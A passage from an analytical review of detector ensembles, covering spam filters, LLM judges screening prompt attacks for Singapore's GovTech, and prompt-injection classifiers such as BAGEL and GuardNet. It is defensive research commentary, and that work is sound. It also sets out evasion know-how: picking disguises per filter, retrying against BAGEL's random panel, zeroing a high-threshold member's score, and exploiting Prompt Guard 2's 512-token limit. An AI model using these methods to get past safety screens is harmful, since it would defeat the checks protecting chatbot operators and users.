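One model can cause most of an ensemble's false alarms. Salman and colleagues also tested seven spam models that others had published on the website Hugging Face. Under the flag-if-any rule, the best three together flagged 0.82% of harmless messages, and all seven together flagged 13.90%. One of the seven flagged 13.02% by itself.

For bank alerts and one-time passwords, where blocking a real message does the most harm, Salman and colleagues recommend a majority or unanimous rule because it raises fewer false alarms. They give no false-alarm rates for either rule, but the rates for single models set a limit for the majority of seven. At least four models must flag a message, so even if the LSTM and the CNN both flag it, at least two of the other five must too. The false-alarm rates of those five add up to 1.66%, and each false alarm by the majority requires at least two of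 them to be wrong, so the majority can flag at most half that, or 0.83% of harmless messages.

The majority vote may therefore have some room to lower its members' thresholds and catch more spam, so the experiment doesn't prove that it is worse than BERT at the same false-alarm rate. But BERT's own false-alarm rate is only 0.30%, and a 60-point gap is a lot to close by adjusting thresholds.

### Training one model on the disguises

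A developer can also teach a single model to recognise the disguises by adding disguised messages, correctly labelled, to its training data. This is called adversarial training. Salman and colleagues disguised a tenth of the spam in all nine ways and retrained BERT. Its detection of spam with look-alike letters rose from 41.3% to 99.5%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%.

They also built a hybrid ensemble of fastText, the LSTM and a version of BERT that had trained on only two of the disguises, inserted letters and invisible characters:

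| Filter | False-alarm rate | Altered spacing | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT trained on all disguises | 0.82% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| BERT trained on two disguises | not given | 96.4% | 98.7% | 79.7% |
| Hybrid, flag-if-any | 2.94% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 88.6% |
| Hybrid, majority vote | not given | 83.2% | 78.9% | 48.6% |

On look-alike letters, the fully trained BERT caught more spam than the hybrid and raised fewer than a third as many false alarms, so the comparison needs no adjustment for false alarms. The hybrid did better on invisible characters, by about 4 points, and a fairer test would have used an ensemble whose members had all trained on every disguise. Still, a developer who already has examples of a disguise seems to gain more by training a good model on them than by adding models without that training to a vote.

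This was an easy test for the retrained BERT, because it was tested on the same nine kinds of disguise it had been trained on. The paper also describes the training examples as coming from the test set in one passage and from the training set in another. If the first description is right, some of the messages used for evaluation may have been in the training data.

A larger model can resist disguises without being trained on disguised messages. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) trained Mixtral, a freely downloadable language model, on ordinary messages from the same collection and tested it on spam disguised in the same ways. It caught 97.4% of spam disguised with look-alike letters and at least as much under every other disguise, while flagging 0.96% of harmless messages. GPT-4, given only a prompt and no training for the task, caught between 98.7% and 99.7% under every disguise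 and flagged 0.20% of harmless messages.

GPT-4 caught nearly all the disguised spam but, oddly, missed 14.31% of the ordinary test spam. The messages chosen for disguising were probably not typical, because GPT-4 also caught 98.7% of them in their original form. In the 2026 study, some models instead did worse on the chosen messages than on the test spam as a whole. The support vector machine caught 90.5% of all the test spam but only 76.8% of the sample before it was disguised. Comparisons between rules on the same sample are still valid, but the exact rates might not hold for other spam.

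### A disguise that no member had seen

Voting might be most useful against tricks that spammers haven't used yet, because developers can't train on them. Salman and colleagues tested this case with the BERT that had trained on only two disguises. Against the other visible disguises, it came within 2.3 points of the fully trained version and sometimes beat it, so its training on inserted letters evidently helped with other spelling changes. That training helped much less with look-alike letters, where this BERT caught 79.7%, about 20 points less than the fully trained one.

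Under flag-if-any, the hybrid caught 88.6% of the same messages, though none of its members had trained on look-alike letters. BERT alone missed 20.3% of the messages, and fastText and the LSTM caught about 44% of those, or 8.9% of the total. The LSTM alone catches 72.4% of all messages with look-alike letters, so it must do much worse on the ones that BERT misses. The LSTM's misses overlap with BERT's, but it is still useful as a second model.

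Adding fastText and the LSTM gained at most 1.2 points on the other unseen disguises that can reach a phone intact. The comparison again doesn't hold false-alarm rates equal. The results don't include the partly trained BERT's false-alarm rate, and the hybrid's 2.94% comes mostly from the LSTM. Lowering BERT's threshold might have recovered some of the 8.9 points without any vote.

### Attackers who know the detector

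Salman and colleagues describe an attacker who can send messages to a filter and see its verdicts, but they report no attack on an ensemble. They used the same set of disguised messages for every model and every voting rule, so their comparison of the rules is a static test.

A spammer who knew these results could choose whichever of the eight usable disguises works best against each filter. Look-alike letters work best against the original BERT, which then catches 41.3%, and altered spacing works best against the LSTM, which then catches 49.7%. Look-alike letters also work best against a flag-if-any ensemble of these two and fastText, but it still catches 83.4%. The ensemble does better because its members are weak against different disguises. But a real spammer could combine disguises or keep revising a message until it got through, and the researchers tested neither.

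Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, set a harder test, using detectors that look for rumours in tweets. They assumed that attackers know how the detector works, and they tried four attack methods that change letters, words or whole sentences. For each detector, this was the success rate of the most effective method:

| Detector | Highest attack success rate |
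| --- | --- |
| BERT alone | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 63.4% |
| Five models with fixed weights and adversarial training | 27.0% |
| Five models, using the most certain one for each tweet | 24.4% |
| BERT alone, averaged over rephrasings of the tweet | 31.9% |
| Five models, averaged over rephrasings of the tweet | 19.7% |

Here, combining models helped much more than adversarial training did, whereas the reverse was true for look-alike letters. Adversarial training works best when the attacks resemble the training examples, as they did for Salman and colleagues' BERT. But BERT may not be the strongest of the five models, and the attack success rate doesn't count false alarms. Much of the improvement is possible without a second classifier. Having a language model rephrase the tweet several times and averaging BERT's scores for all the versions cut the attack success rate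 from 75.0% to 31.9%.

Chai and colleagues' final design is a weighted vote that combines five models with rephrasing and adversarial training, and recalculates the weights for every tweet. They also ran it with each of the five models alone. Three attack methods used in training succeeded 10.6% of the time against the full ensemble and 13.6% against XLNet, the hardest of the five models to fool. A fourth method, new to both, succeeded 13.2% of the time against the ensemble and 23.1% against XLNet.

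The ensemble probably didn't achieve this just by flagging more tweets. Its F1 score, which falls when false alarms rise, was 84.9% on the three familiar attacks, while none of the five models alone exceeded 78.0%. This is weaker evidence than a test at a fixed false-alarm rate would give.

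## Singapore's weighted mixture of language-model judges

In March 2026, Le and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested weighted votes of LLM judges, with weights fixed in advance. They wanted a better screen for the chatbots that the public service offers citizens, so they compared single judges with every possible group of two, three and four.

### From verdict to score

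Each judge reads the whole conversation and fills in the same form. It first sets aside any fictional, academic or historical framing to find the underlying request. It then assigns the request to a category, such as a routine work instruction or an attempt to bypass safety rules, and rates the possible harm. Next it has to challenge its own draft verdict, for example by asking whether a text it has flagged might be a legitimate instruction in blunt language. Only then does it return a final verdict and a level of confidence, which Le and colleagues convert to a number:

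| Confidence | Verdict "safe" | Verdict "attack" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The form itself seems to help. With every model tested, it produced a higher F1 than an OpenAI prompt that asks for a verdict and a confidence score without the steps in between. Letting the models do their own additional reasoning lowered F1 every time.

### The test texts

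The test set has 770 harmless prompts and 159 attacks. The researchers picked the harmless prompts by hand from real chatbot traffic and included some that look like attacks. In one of these, the user told the bot to ignore nearly all the earlier prompts, then asked about claiming back a taxi fare. False-alarm rates are therefore probably higher on this test set than in ordinary traffic.

The attacks came from automated red-teaming, in which one copy of GPT-4o wrote attacks on the public chatbots, another evaluated the results, and the first revised its attempts. Because the attacker adapted only to the chatbots, this was a static test of the judges.

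It is also mostly a test on jailbreaks. The judges' instructions define a prompt attack as an attempt to evade safety guardrails or get harmful content out of a model. That definition doesn't cover a stranger's email asking an assistant to forward a sales report. Some of the labels are debatable. One of the published attacks asks how communities can organise in response to government policies, and a judge that let it through was marked wrong.

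### Five judges with similar F1 scores

Le and colleagues built their mixtures from five judges. With the threshold at 0.5, each did as follows on its own (the false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall):

| Judge | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | F1 | Seconds per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 0.4% | 0.871 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.3% | 3.6% | 0.863 | 5.9 |
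| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% | 1.9% | 0.863 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 4.8% | 0.854 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86.8% | 3.9% | 0.844 | 1.5 |

The judges have similar F1 scores but make very different mistakes. GPT-5.1 flagged only 3 harmless prompts and missed 34 attacks, while Gemini 3 Flash flagged 37 harmless prompts and missed 13 attacks. Which judge is strongest depends on how many false alarms the developer can accept.

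Resetting the thresholds to equalise false alarms is difficult here because a judge with six possible scores has only five useful thresholds. A weighted sum of several judges' scores can take many more values, so the developer can control the false-alarm rate more finely. This is a practical advantage of voting even if the vote is no better than a single judge at recognising attacks.

The two small trained classifiers in the comparison did far worse than the judges, catching 16% and 40% of the attacks. The figures for Amazon's commercial detector are probably wrong. They imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. Swapped labels would explain this better than a bad detector would.

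### Searching for the weights

Each mixture is a standard weighted vote. Le and colleagues chose its weights and threshold by grid search, trying many evenly spaced combinations and keeping the one with the highest F1.

The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, because choosing and testing the weights on the same texts would have overstated their performance. They divided the texts into five parts, found the best weights and threshold on four, and tested them on the fifth. They did this five times, holding out a different part each time, and averaged the five F1 scores. For single judges, they chose only the threshold this way. Each round had about 127 attacks for choosing the weights and about 32 for testing them.

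Le and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter if the best weights fall between two points on the grid, because two judges with six possible scores each can produce only 36 pairs of scores, so many different weights give the same rule.

The argument is correct, but their example of it is not. They take two judges, A and B, with a threshold of 0.8, and state that weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the same rule as weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose A returns 0.4 and B returns 1.0:

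0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.76

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.82

The first weighting lets the text through and the second flags it. Weights of 0.40 and 0.60 do give the same rule as 0.42 and 0.58. At this threshold, the rule changes only when A's weight crosses certain values:

| Weight on A | If B returns 1.0, the text is flagged when A returns at least |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20 to just under 0.25 | 0.2 |
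| 0.25 to just under 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 0.33 to just under 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 |

(All of these also flag a text if A returns 1.0 and B returns 0.8.) Weights from 0 to 1 produce only 11 different rules at a threshold of 0.8. A grid with steps of 0.1 happens to hit each rule once, so a finer grid would find no new rules at that threshold.

With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8, the vote flags a text only if both judges call it an attack and at least one is highly confident, so an attacker can get through by fooling whichever judge is easier to fool. With a threshold of 0.3, the same weights would flag a text whenever either judge was highly confident it was an attack. Le and colleagues report the mixtures' F1 scores without the fitted weights or thresholds, so we can't tell which kind of rule the search produced.

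### Gains and losses from adding judges

The best result for each size of group was:

| Group | Members | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | GPT-5.1 | 0.8800 |
| Two | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | 0.8964 |
| Three | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9014 |
| Four | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8988 |

Adding judges usually did not help. Only 4 of the 10 pairs did better than their stronger member, and the worst pair scored 0.028 lower. Only 2 of the 10 groups of three did better than the best pair they contained, and all five groups of four did worse than their best group of three. Le and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose judges carefully and that adding more is likely to worsen performance.

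That comparison is a stricter test of the large groups than a comparison with their strongest single member would be. By my count from the table of results, 14 of the 25 mixtures beat their strongest member, including four of the five groups of four. Most of the benefit comes from pairing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5-mini, though. All seven mixtures that contain both scored at least 0.888, while the seven that contain GPT-5.1 without GPT-5-mini averaged 0.878, slightly less than GPT-5.1 alone.

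Both judges in that pair come from the same developer, which is surprising given the evidence that models from one developer tend to share mistakes. They also raise the fewest false alarms of all the judges. That may be why they combine well, since a vote between them can use a looser threshold.

Overfitting is a likelier cause of the losses than the conflicting signals from extra judges that Le and colleagues blame. If the search can give an extra judge a weight of zero, adding that judge can't lower the best F1 on the texts used for fitting, because a zero weight leaves the smaller mixture unchanged. But each extra judge gives the search many more rules to choose from, and the rule that scores best on 127 attacks may do so by luck and then fail on the next 32. A developer with thousands of labelled attacks might see fewer losses.

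The search also optimized F1 on a collection in which 17% of the texts were attacks. If attacks are much rarer in real traffic, false alarms matter more and different weights would be better.

### Whether the gain is real

The best group of three beat the best single judge by 0.021. This is small compared with the uncertainty from testing on only 159 attacks. For a judge that catches 83% of attacks, the standard error of recall is

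√(0.83 × 0.17 / 159) ≈ 0.03

The standard error of F1 is a little smaller, at about 0.02, or roughly the size of the gain.

These figures overstate the uncertainty about the difference, because the single judge and the mixture saw the same texts and both score higher if those texts are easy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers report the differences between models question by question for this reason. Here, a gain of 0.021 means about six fewer mistakes in 929 texts. If the two screens disagreed on only six texts and the mixture was right each time, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If they disagreed on 20 texts and the mixture was right on 13, the figure would be about 26%. The published scores don't show how often the two screens disagreed.

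The judges' answers also vary between runs, even at the setting meant to make them most consistent. Le and colleagues suggest judging each prompt several times in future, which could help a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that averaging repeated answers, combined with paired comparisons, can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

Cross-validation keeps the fitting of weights from inflating each mixture's score, but it does not correct for picking the best of 25 mixtures after seeing all their test scores. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, studied this problem with 124 variants of classifiers and warned that reporting only the most favourable results can make a method look substantially better than it is. If the 25 mixtures were equally good and each score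 had an independent chance error of 0.01, the best would look about 0.02 better than it was. The real bias is probably smaller, because the mixtures share judges and texts, and because GPT-5.1 was itself the best of five.

The consistent results for GPT-5.1 with GPT-5-mini are some reason to think the pair is better than either judge alone. But all seven mixtures reuse the same two sets of verdicts, so they are weaker evidence than seven separate successes. Without false-alarm rates for the mixtures, even a real gain in F1 wouldn't show whether the vote catches more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

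### Other panels of language models

Results from other tasks are similarly mixed. Trad and Chehab (2024), in *To Ensemble or Not*, had five language models classify 1,000 web addresses, half of them phishing. A majority vote of all five did no better than GPT-4 alone, which was right up to 94.6% of the time. Without GPT-4 and the weakest model, the remaining three were close in accuracy and their vote beat each of them, but that doesn't help a developer who can use GPT-4.

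Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on general language tasks and included a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy:

| Task | Best single judge | Majority vote | Accuracy-weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How two sentences relate, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| How two sentences relate, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
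| Which explanation is likelier | 91.2% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Which of two answers is better | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Weighting hardly changed anything. One reason is probably that the judges were similar in accuracy (between 64% and 72% on the first task), so their weights were nearly equal. Kohli's own explanation is that they made the same mistakes. To measure this, the paper estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

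effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the first task φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This may matter for the Singapore design, in which every judge works through the same steps. Even if those steps improve each judge, they could also make the judges' mistakes more alike, though nobody has tested this on prompt attacks.

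A panel with few effective votes can still outperform its individual judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels, a panel of 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes by the same formula, yet it outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families, so adding a new model helped more than adding a new prompt.

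Yang measured what a fourth judge adds to a screen in which any one of three judges can block an agent's action. The test used every group of three from four judges. If a request for human review counts as a miss, the fourth judge caught 22 actions that the other three had missed, summed over the four groups, while a set of pattern-matching rules caught 86. If a request for review counts as a catch, the fourth judge caught 21 and the rules caught 31.

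There is less evidence about attacks on the judges themselves. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on language models used as general evaluators succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a single model. It succeeded 39% of the time against committees of three models, 27% against five and 19% against seven. The rate may have fallen partly because some attacks that work on one model fail on another, since only 50–63% transferred between the freely downloadable models. An attacker who optimised against the whole committee might succeed more often.

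### The judge that GovTech deployed

GovTech's live service uses a single judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest F1 of the five and takes about 1.5 seconds per prompt. Even if all the judges run at once, a vote takes at least as long as its slowest judge, so the best pair would take at least 4 seconds on average and the best group of three nearly 6. Le and colleagues recommend the pair of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini for labelling texts offline, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

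A mixture also needs more maintenance than a single judge. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists June 1, 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, less than three months after the study appeared, and requests to Google's retired models fail. A developer who uses one judge then has to test a replacement and perhaps reset its threshold. With a weighted vote, this work recurs whenever any member is retired, and the developer also has to refit all the weights.

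## Ensembles of small prompt-injection classifiers

The judges in the Singapore study took between 1.5 and 6 seconds per prompt. A small classifier can screen a prompt in a fraction of a second, so running several at once is still practical. Three recent designs do this. One uses nine copies of the same model trained on different attacks, another uses three small networks of the same type, and the third combines three different types of model.

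### BAGEL's nine copies of one classifier

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, an ensemble of nine copies of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters. Each copy was trained further on a different public collection of attacks and harmless prompts, ranging in size from 1,042 to 252,956 texts. This differs from bagging, which the name refers to, where each member learns from a random sample of the same collection.

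For each incoming prompt, BAGEL draws some of the nine members at random, typically five. Each member has its own threshold, which Hassan and colleagues set to give the highest F1 on texts from that member's own collection. BAGEL shifts each score so that the threshold falls at 0.5:

shifted score = score − threshold + 0.5

It then averages the shifted scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.5.

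Every member has the same weight in this average, but its influence depends on its threshold. Suppose four members have thresholds of 0.5 and each scores an attack at 0.7, while a fifth has a threshold of 0.9 and scores it at 0. The shifted scores are 0.7 four times and −0.4 once. Their average is 0.48, just below the cutoff of 0.5, so the attack gets through even though four of the five members flagged it. A member with a high threshold can do little to get a text flagged, but an attacker gains a lot by pushing its score to 0.

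Hassan and colleagues also tried replacing one random member with one chosen by a router, a small language model that predicts which of the nine collections a prompt most resembles. An earlier version of their paper used a random forest as the router, based only on surface features such as a prompt's length and its share of spaces and capital letters. It identified the right collection about 80% of the time, compared with about 55% for always choosing the largest. The collections must therefore differ a good deal in style, and each member may have learned some of that style along with the attacks. A router also gives attackers some influence over which member classifies their text, since they control its length and capital letters.

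### BAGEL on familiar and unfamiliar texts

The earlier version of the paper reported an F1 of 0.92, but the test texts came from the same nine collections as the training texts. The current version tests BAGEL on five other collections, with much worse results:

| | Earlier version, five members | Current version, five random members | Current version, router's choice and two random members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
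| Source of test texts | Training collections | Other collections | Other collections |
| Miss rate | 9.5% | 34.2% | 32.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.6% | 30.7% | 28.8% |
| F1 | 0.922 | 0.757 | 0.772 |

The two versions also differ in one training collection, the router and the method for setting thresholds, so the unfamiliar texts may not explain the whole drop.

BAGEL's F1 of 0.757 is lower than the 0.886 a screen would score by flagging every text, since 4,243 of the 5,340 test texts are attacks. If only one text in a hundred were an attack, about 2% of BAGEL's flags would be correct at the same error rates. Some of the harmless test prompts were hard to classify, including 210 written to resemble attacks, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms.

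A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the classifiers might then catch few attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several detectors on a mixture of unfamiliar texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. The best detector by overall ranking was an LLM judge. Two versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds.

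Hassan and colleagues don't give a score for BAGEL's strongest member, so we can't tell whether the ensemble beats it. Sending each prompt to one randomly chosen member gave an F1 of 0.710, and using five members raised it by 0.047. The best of the nine members could easily beat a typical one by that much. With three members instead of five, the router lowered both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so it did not simply trade one kind of error for the other.

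All these tests were static. Hassan and colleagues assume an attacker who types into a chatbot and knows nothing about how the system works. Their attacks are mostly jailbreaks, and even what they call prompt injection comes from the user, not from a third party.

### GuardNet and its best member

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, did compare an ensemble with one of its members on the same texts. GuardNet has three members with about 15 million parameters each. All three are small recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence, here in both directions. They differ mainly in how they were trained:

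- GuardNet-v3 raises few false alarms and is meant to steady the ensemble.
- GuardNet-v9 learned from equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, and it is better at catching jailbreaks.
- GuardNet-T2 sorts texts into 15 classes, one of them harmless. Its score is 1 minus the probability it gives to the harmless class.

GuardNet averages the three scores with equal weights and flags a text if the average exceeds 0.65. Neves and colleagues describe a training method that takes at most 8,000 texts from any one source, requires a minimum number of each important kind of attack, and includes harmless texts that look like attacks.

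The evaluation used two test sets. The first has 50 texts written by a language model and overlaps somewhat with publicly known attacks. The second, from JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones, all new to the classifiers.

| Measure | GuardNet-v3 alone | All three members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 on 50 texts | 0.872 | 0.923 |
| F1 on 200 new prompts | 0.667 | 0.714 |
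| AUROC on 200 new prompts | 0.650 | 0.747 |

The gain on the first set comes from a few texts at most, and the ensemble's score there depends heavily on its threshold. Its F1 was only 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.65. On the second set, GuardNet-v3's F1 was 0.667, the same as a screen would get by flagging all 200 prompts.

AUROC, the third measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, the ensemble can't improve it just by flagging more prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error of each figure is about 0.04, so a gain of nearly 0.10 is probably not due to luck alone. This is the best evidence from the three designs that averaging small classifiers can work better than using one good member alone. But Neves and colleagues give no AUROC for the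 other two members on these prompts, and one of them might have done better than GuardNet-v3.

Another reason for caution is that an earlier GuardNet ensemble with the same three members, averaging and threshold had an F1 of 0.872 on the first set, no better than GuardNet-v3 alone, and 0.674 on the second. Neves and colleagues' descriptions of the two ensembles don't explain why the final one did better.

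Even GuardNet's final ensemble would be hard to use on prompts like these. At a threshold of 0.80, which gave the best F1 on this set, it caught 85% of the harmful requests and flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Mistral-7B, a general language model about 150 times as large, caught 87% and flagged 19%. At its normal, lower threshold of 0.65, GuardNet would flag at least 53% of the harmless prompts.

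The 200 prompts are also a poor test of a prompt-injection screen. ProtectAI's injection detector scored a perfect F1 on the first set and zero on the second. Neves and colleagues take this as a sign that it had memorised public attacks. But the detector may not treat a plainly worded harmful request as an injection. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a separate study, also found that it caught no harmful requests. Nobody tested GuardNet against an attacker who adapted to it.

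### PromptForest and disagreement

appleroll-research's *PromptForest*, an open-source project, combines three more varied members. One is Meta's Prompt Guard and another is Vijil Dome, which uses a different language model called ModernBERT. The last is a set of decision trees that works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Together they have about 237 million parameters.

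PromptForest combines the scores of its three members by weighted vote, with larger weights for more accurate members and a threshold of 0.5. The project calls the result a "discrepancy-weighted risk score", but disagreement between members doesn't affect the weights. It goes into a separate uncertainty figure, which is twice the standard deviation of the three scores, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with equal weights, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a combined score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.71. Three scores of 0.6 give the same combined score but an uncertainty of zero.

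The uncertainty score could help against an attacker who fools only some of the members. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 average 0.35, so the vote lets the text through, but the uncertainty is 0.78. A developer could send such texts to a person for review. That would work much like a flag-if-any rule and would also send the reviewer harmless texts that one member wrongly flagged. The project reports no test of how many attacks or harmless texts a reviewer would receive.

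The project compares PromptForest with Sentinel v2, a single model from the company Qualifire:

| | PromptForest | Sentinel v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 97.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.642 | 0.760 |
| Average time per prompt | 141 ms | 226 ms |
| Parameters | about 237 million | about 600 million |

Calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident about each of 100 texts and right about 80 of them has a gap of 10 percentage points. PromptForest's confidence matches its accuracy more closely, but it makes more than three times as many mistakes, which matters more to a developer who blocks texts automatically.

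appleroll-research doesn't report a false-alarm rate, scores for the three members alone or a test against an adaptive attacker. The comparison therefore shows that a single larger model was more accurate than the vote, but not whether the vote beat its own strongest member.

### Do similar members miss the same attacks?

BAGEL trains copies of one base model on different data, GuardNet uses classifiers that share a design, and PromptForest combines classifiers of different designs. None of the three projects reports how often its classifiers miss the same attacks, though that overlap largely determines how much voting can improve on a single classifier.

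Two classifiers built on the same language model can behave differently. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared detectors from ProtectAI and deepset, both built on DeBERTa. On datasets they had not been trained on, ProtectAI's detector caught 8% of indirect prompt injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts, while deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks and flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. They rarely miss the same attack, but only because deepset's flags most texts, harmless or not. To find out whether they have different weaknesses, someone would have to compare their misses at the same false-alarm rate.

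*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) mapped the mistakes of several detectors on one set of texts. The detectors' mistakes clustered in different parts of the set, and no detector was best everywhere, so a router that chose among them could be useful. Some mistakes did overlap, since one detector and a family of related ones all missed attacks inside long, structured documents.

A shared base model can also impose the same limit on every member. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Neves and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and others in which attacks that exploited this limit got past Prompt Guard 2 every time. Training nine copies on different attacks doesn't raise the limit for any of them. PromptForest has some protection if its other two members can read more text at once.

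Using different base models doesn't remove every shared weakness. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors, including ensembles, on attacks against AI agents that browse the web. Combining detectors caught more attacks and raised slightly more false alarms. But the detectors largely missed attacks that contained no explicit instruction, which made up 390 of the 991 attack texts. If every member of an ensemble has learned to look for instructions, they are all likely to miss an attack without one.

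Some attacks may also be hard for any classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of their seven defences separately with the same 100 harmful requests, then compared which requests succeeded. Among the defences other than the strong guard model, the correlation between pairs averaged 0.585. Two runs of the same attack with no defence had a correlation of 0.620. After adjusting for how hard it was to get each request answered, the correlation between defences fell to 0.171. So two members of an ensemble may miss the same attacks for reasons other than their common base, and replacing one with a different model may help less than expected.

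Members can share false alarms as well. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of harmless texts on security-related topics. Prompt Guard 2 and a general safety classifier flagged 15% and 18%, but caught far fewer attacks. About a third of the injection detectors' false alarms had scores above 0.9, too high for any reasonable threshold to exclude. BAGEL gives nine copies of Prompt Guard 2 the same kind of specialised training. If most of them score a harmless text above 0.9, averaging their scores can't prevent the false alarm.

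### Retrying against a random panel

BAGEL is the only one of the three that chooses its members at random. An attacker can't know which five classifiers will screen a text, but can resend it and get a different five.

Suppose for simplicity that each member labels a text as either safe or an injection, and the majority decides. There are 126 ways to choose a panel of five members from nine. If four of the nine mislabel an injection as safe, it gets past every panel that includes at least three of those four, which is 45 of the 126 panels, or 36%. A majority vote of all nine would always catch it, because the other five label it correctly.

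| Members fooled, out of nine | Passes a fixed vote of all nine | Passes a random five, one try | Passes a random five at least once in ten tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Never | 0% | 0% |
| Three | Never | 12% | 72% |
| Four | Never | 36% | 99% |
| Five | Always | 64% | over 99% |

Random selection helps against a text that fools five members if the attacker has only one try. With ten tries that benefit is gone, and texts that a fixed vote would always catch also get through. When Biggio and colleagues proposed random weights for spam filters in 2008, their simulated spammer could not retry. A developer could limit attempts or suspend users after several flags, but neither would do much to stop a stranger who sends emails from many addresses. Always using the same five members for the same text would make resending an identical text useless, but the attacker could change a comma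 to get a different five.

Randomness makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each reply. If an edited text gets through, the edit may have worked or the panel may have been less strict by chance, so the attacker must send more test messages to find out. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) explored an ensemble whose random feedback was meant to mislead attackers who probe it.

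An attacker who has copies of the members doesn't need the replies to try to lower BAGEL's average score. Without the router, the score averaged over every possible draw equals the mean of all nine shifted scores, which the attacker can calculate from the copies. BAGEL's code, base model and training collections are public, so an outsider could train close copies. In image recognition, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) showed that standard attacks made randomised ensembles look more robust than they were, and that an attack designed for the randomness overcame much of their apparent advantage. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that adaptive attacks have often broken randomised defences.

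The better reason to draw five members instead of using all nine is to save computing. Drawing five cut the computing by about 45%, but in the earlier version of the paper it raised the miss rate from 8.0% to 9.6% and the false-alarm rate from 5.1% to 6.7%.

### Speed, cost and adding a member

GuardNet takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. Neves and colleagues estimate this is 400 times faster than a language model on the same hardware. They also point out that GuardNet doesn't generate text or follow instructions, so an attacker can't take it over with an injected command, as they might an LLM judge. The attacker can still find wording that it scores as harmless.

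BAGEL needs more powerful hardware. On a data-centre graphics processor, one member can handle about 197 prompts per second, so five members running one after another can handle about 40. Running them side by side is faster but takes about 5 gigabytes of memory.

BAGEL's most distinctive advantage is that developers can update it without retraining the existing members. When a new kind of attack appears, they train one more copy of Prompt Guard 2 on examples of it, set that copy's threshold and add it to the pool. They also retrain the router if they use it. The smallest of the original collections had only about 1,000 texts, so a new member may not need much data. But Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting examples takes time, and the new attack may get through in the meantime.

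A new member may have little influence on the ensemble. If BAGEL draws five of its ten members at random, the new one classifies only half of all prompts, and the other four members drawn with it may outvote it on the attack it was added to catch. A router can select the new member more often for the relevant prompts, but it has to identify the attack first.

Adding a member can also make a working ensemble worse. In the earlier version of BAGEL, the single classifier chosen by the router did nearly as well as a larger panel for most pool sizes. After the researchers added the ninth and largest collection, relying on the router's choice alone kept false alarms low but missed many attacks. Averaging that choice with randomly drawn members restored the balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

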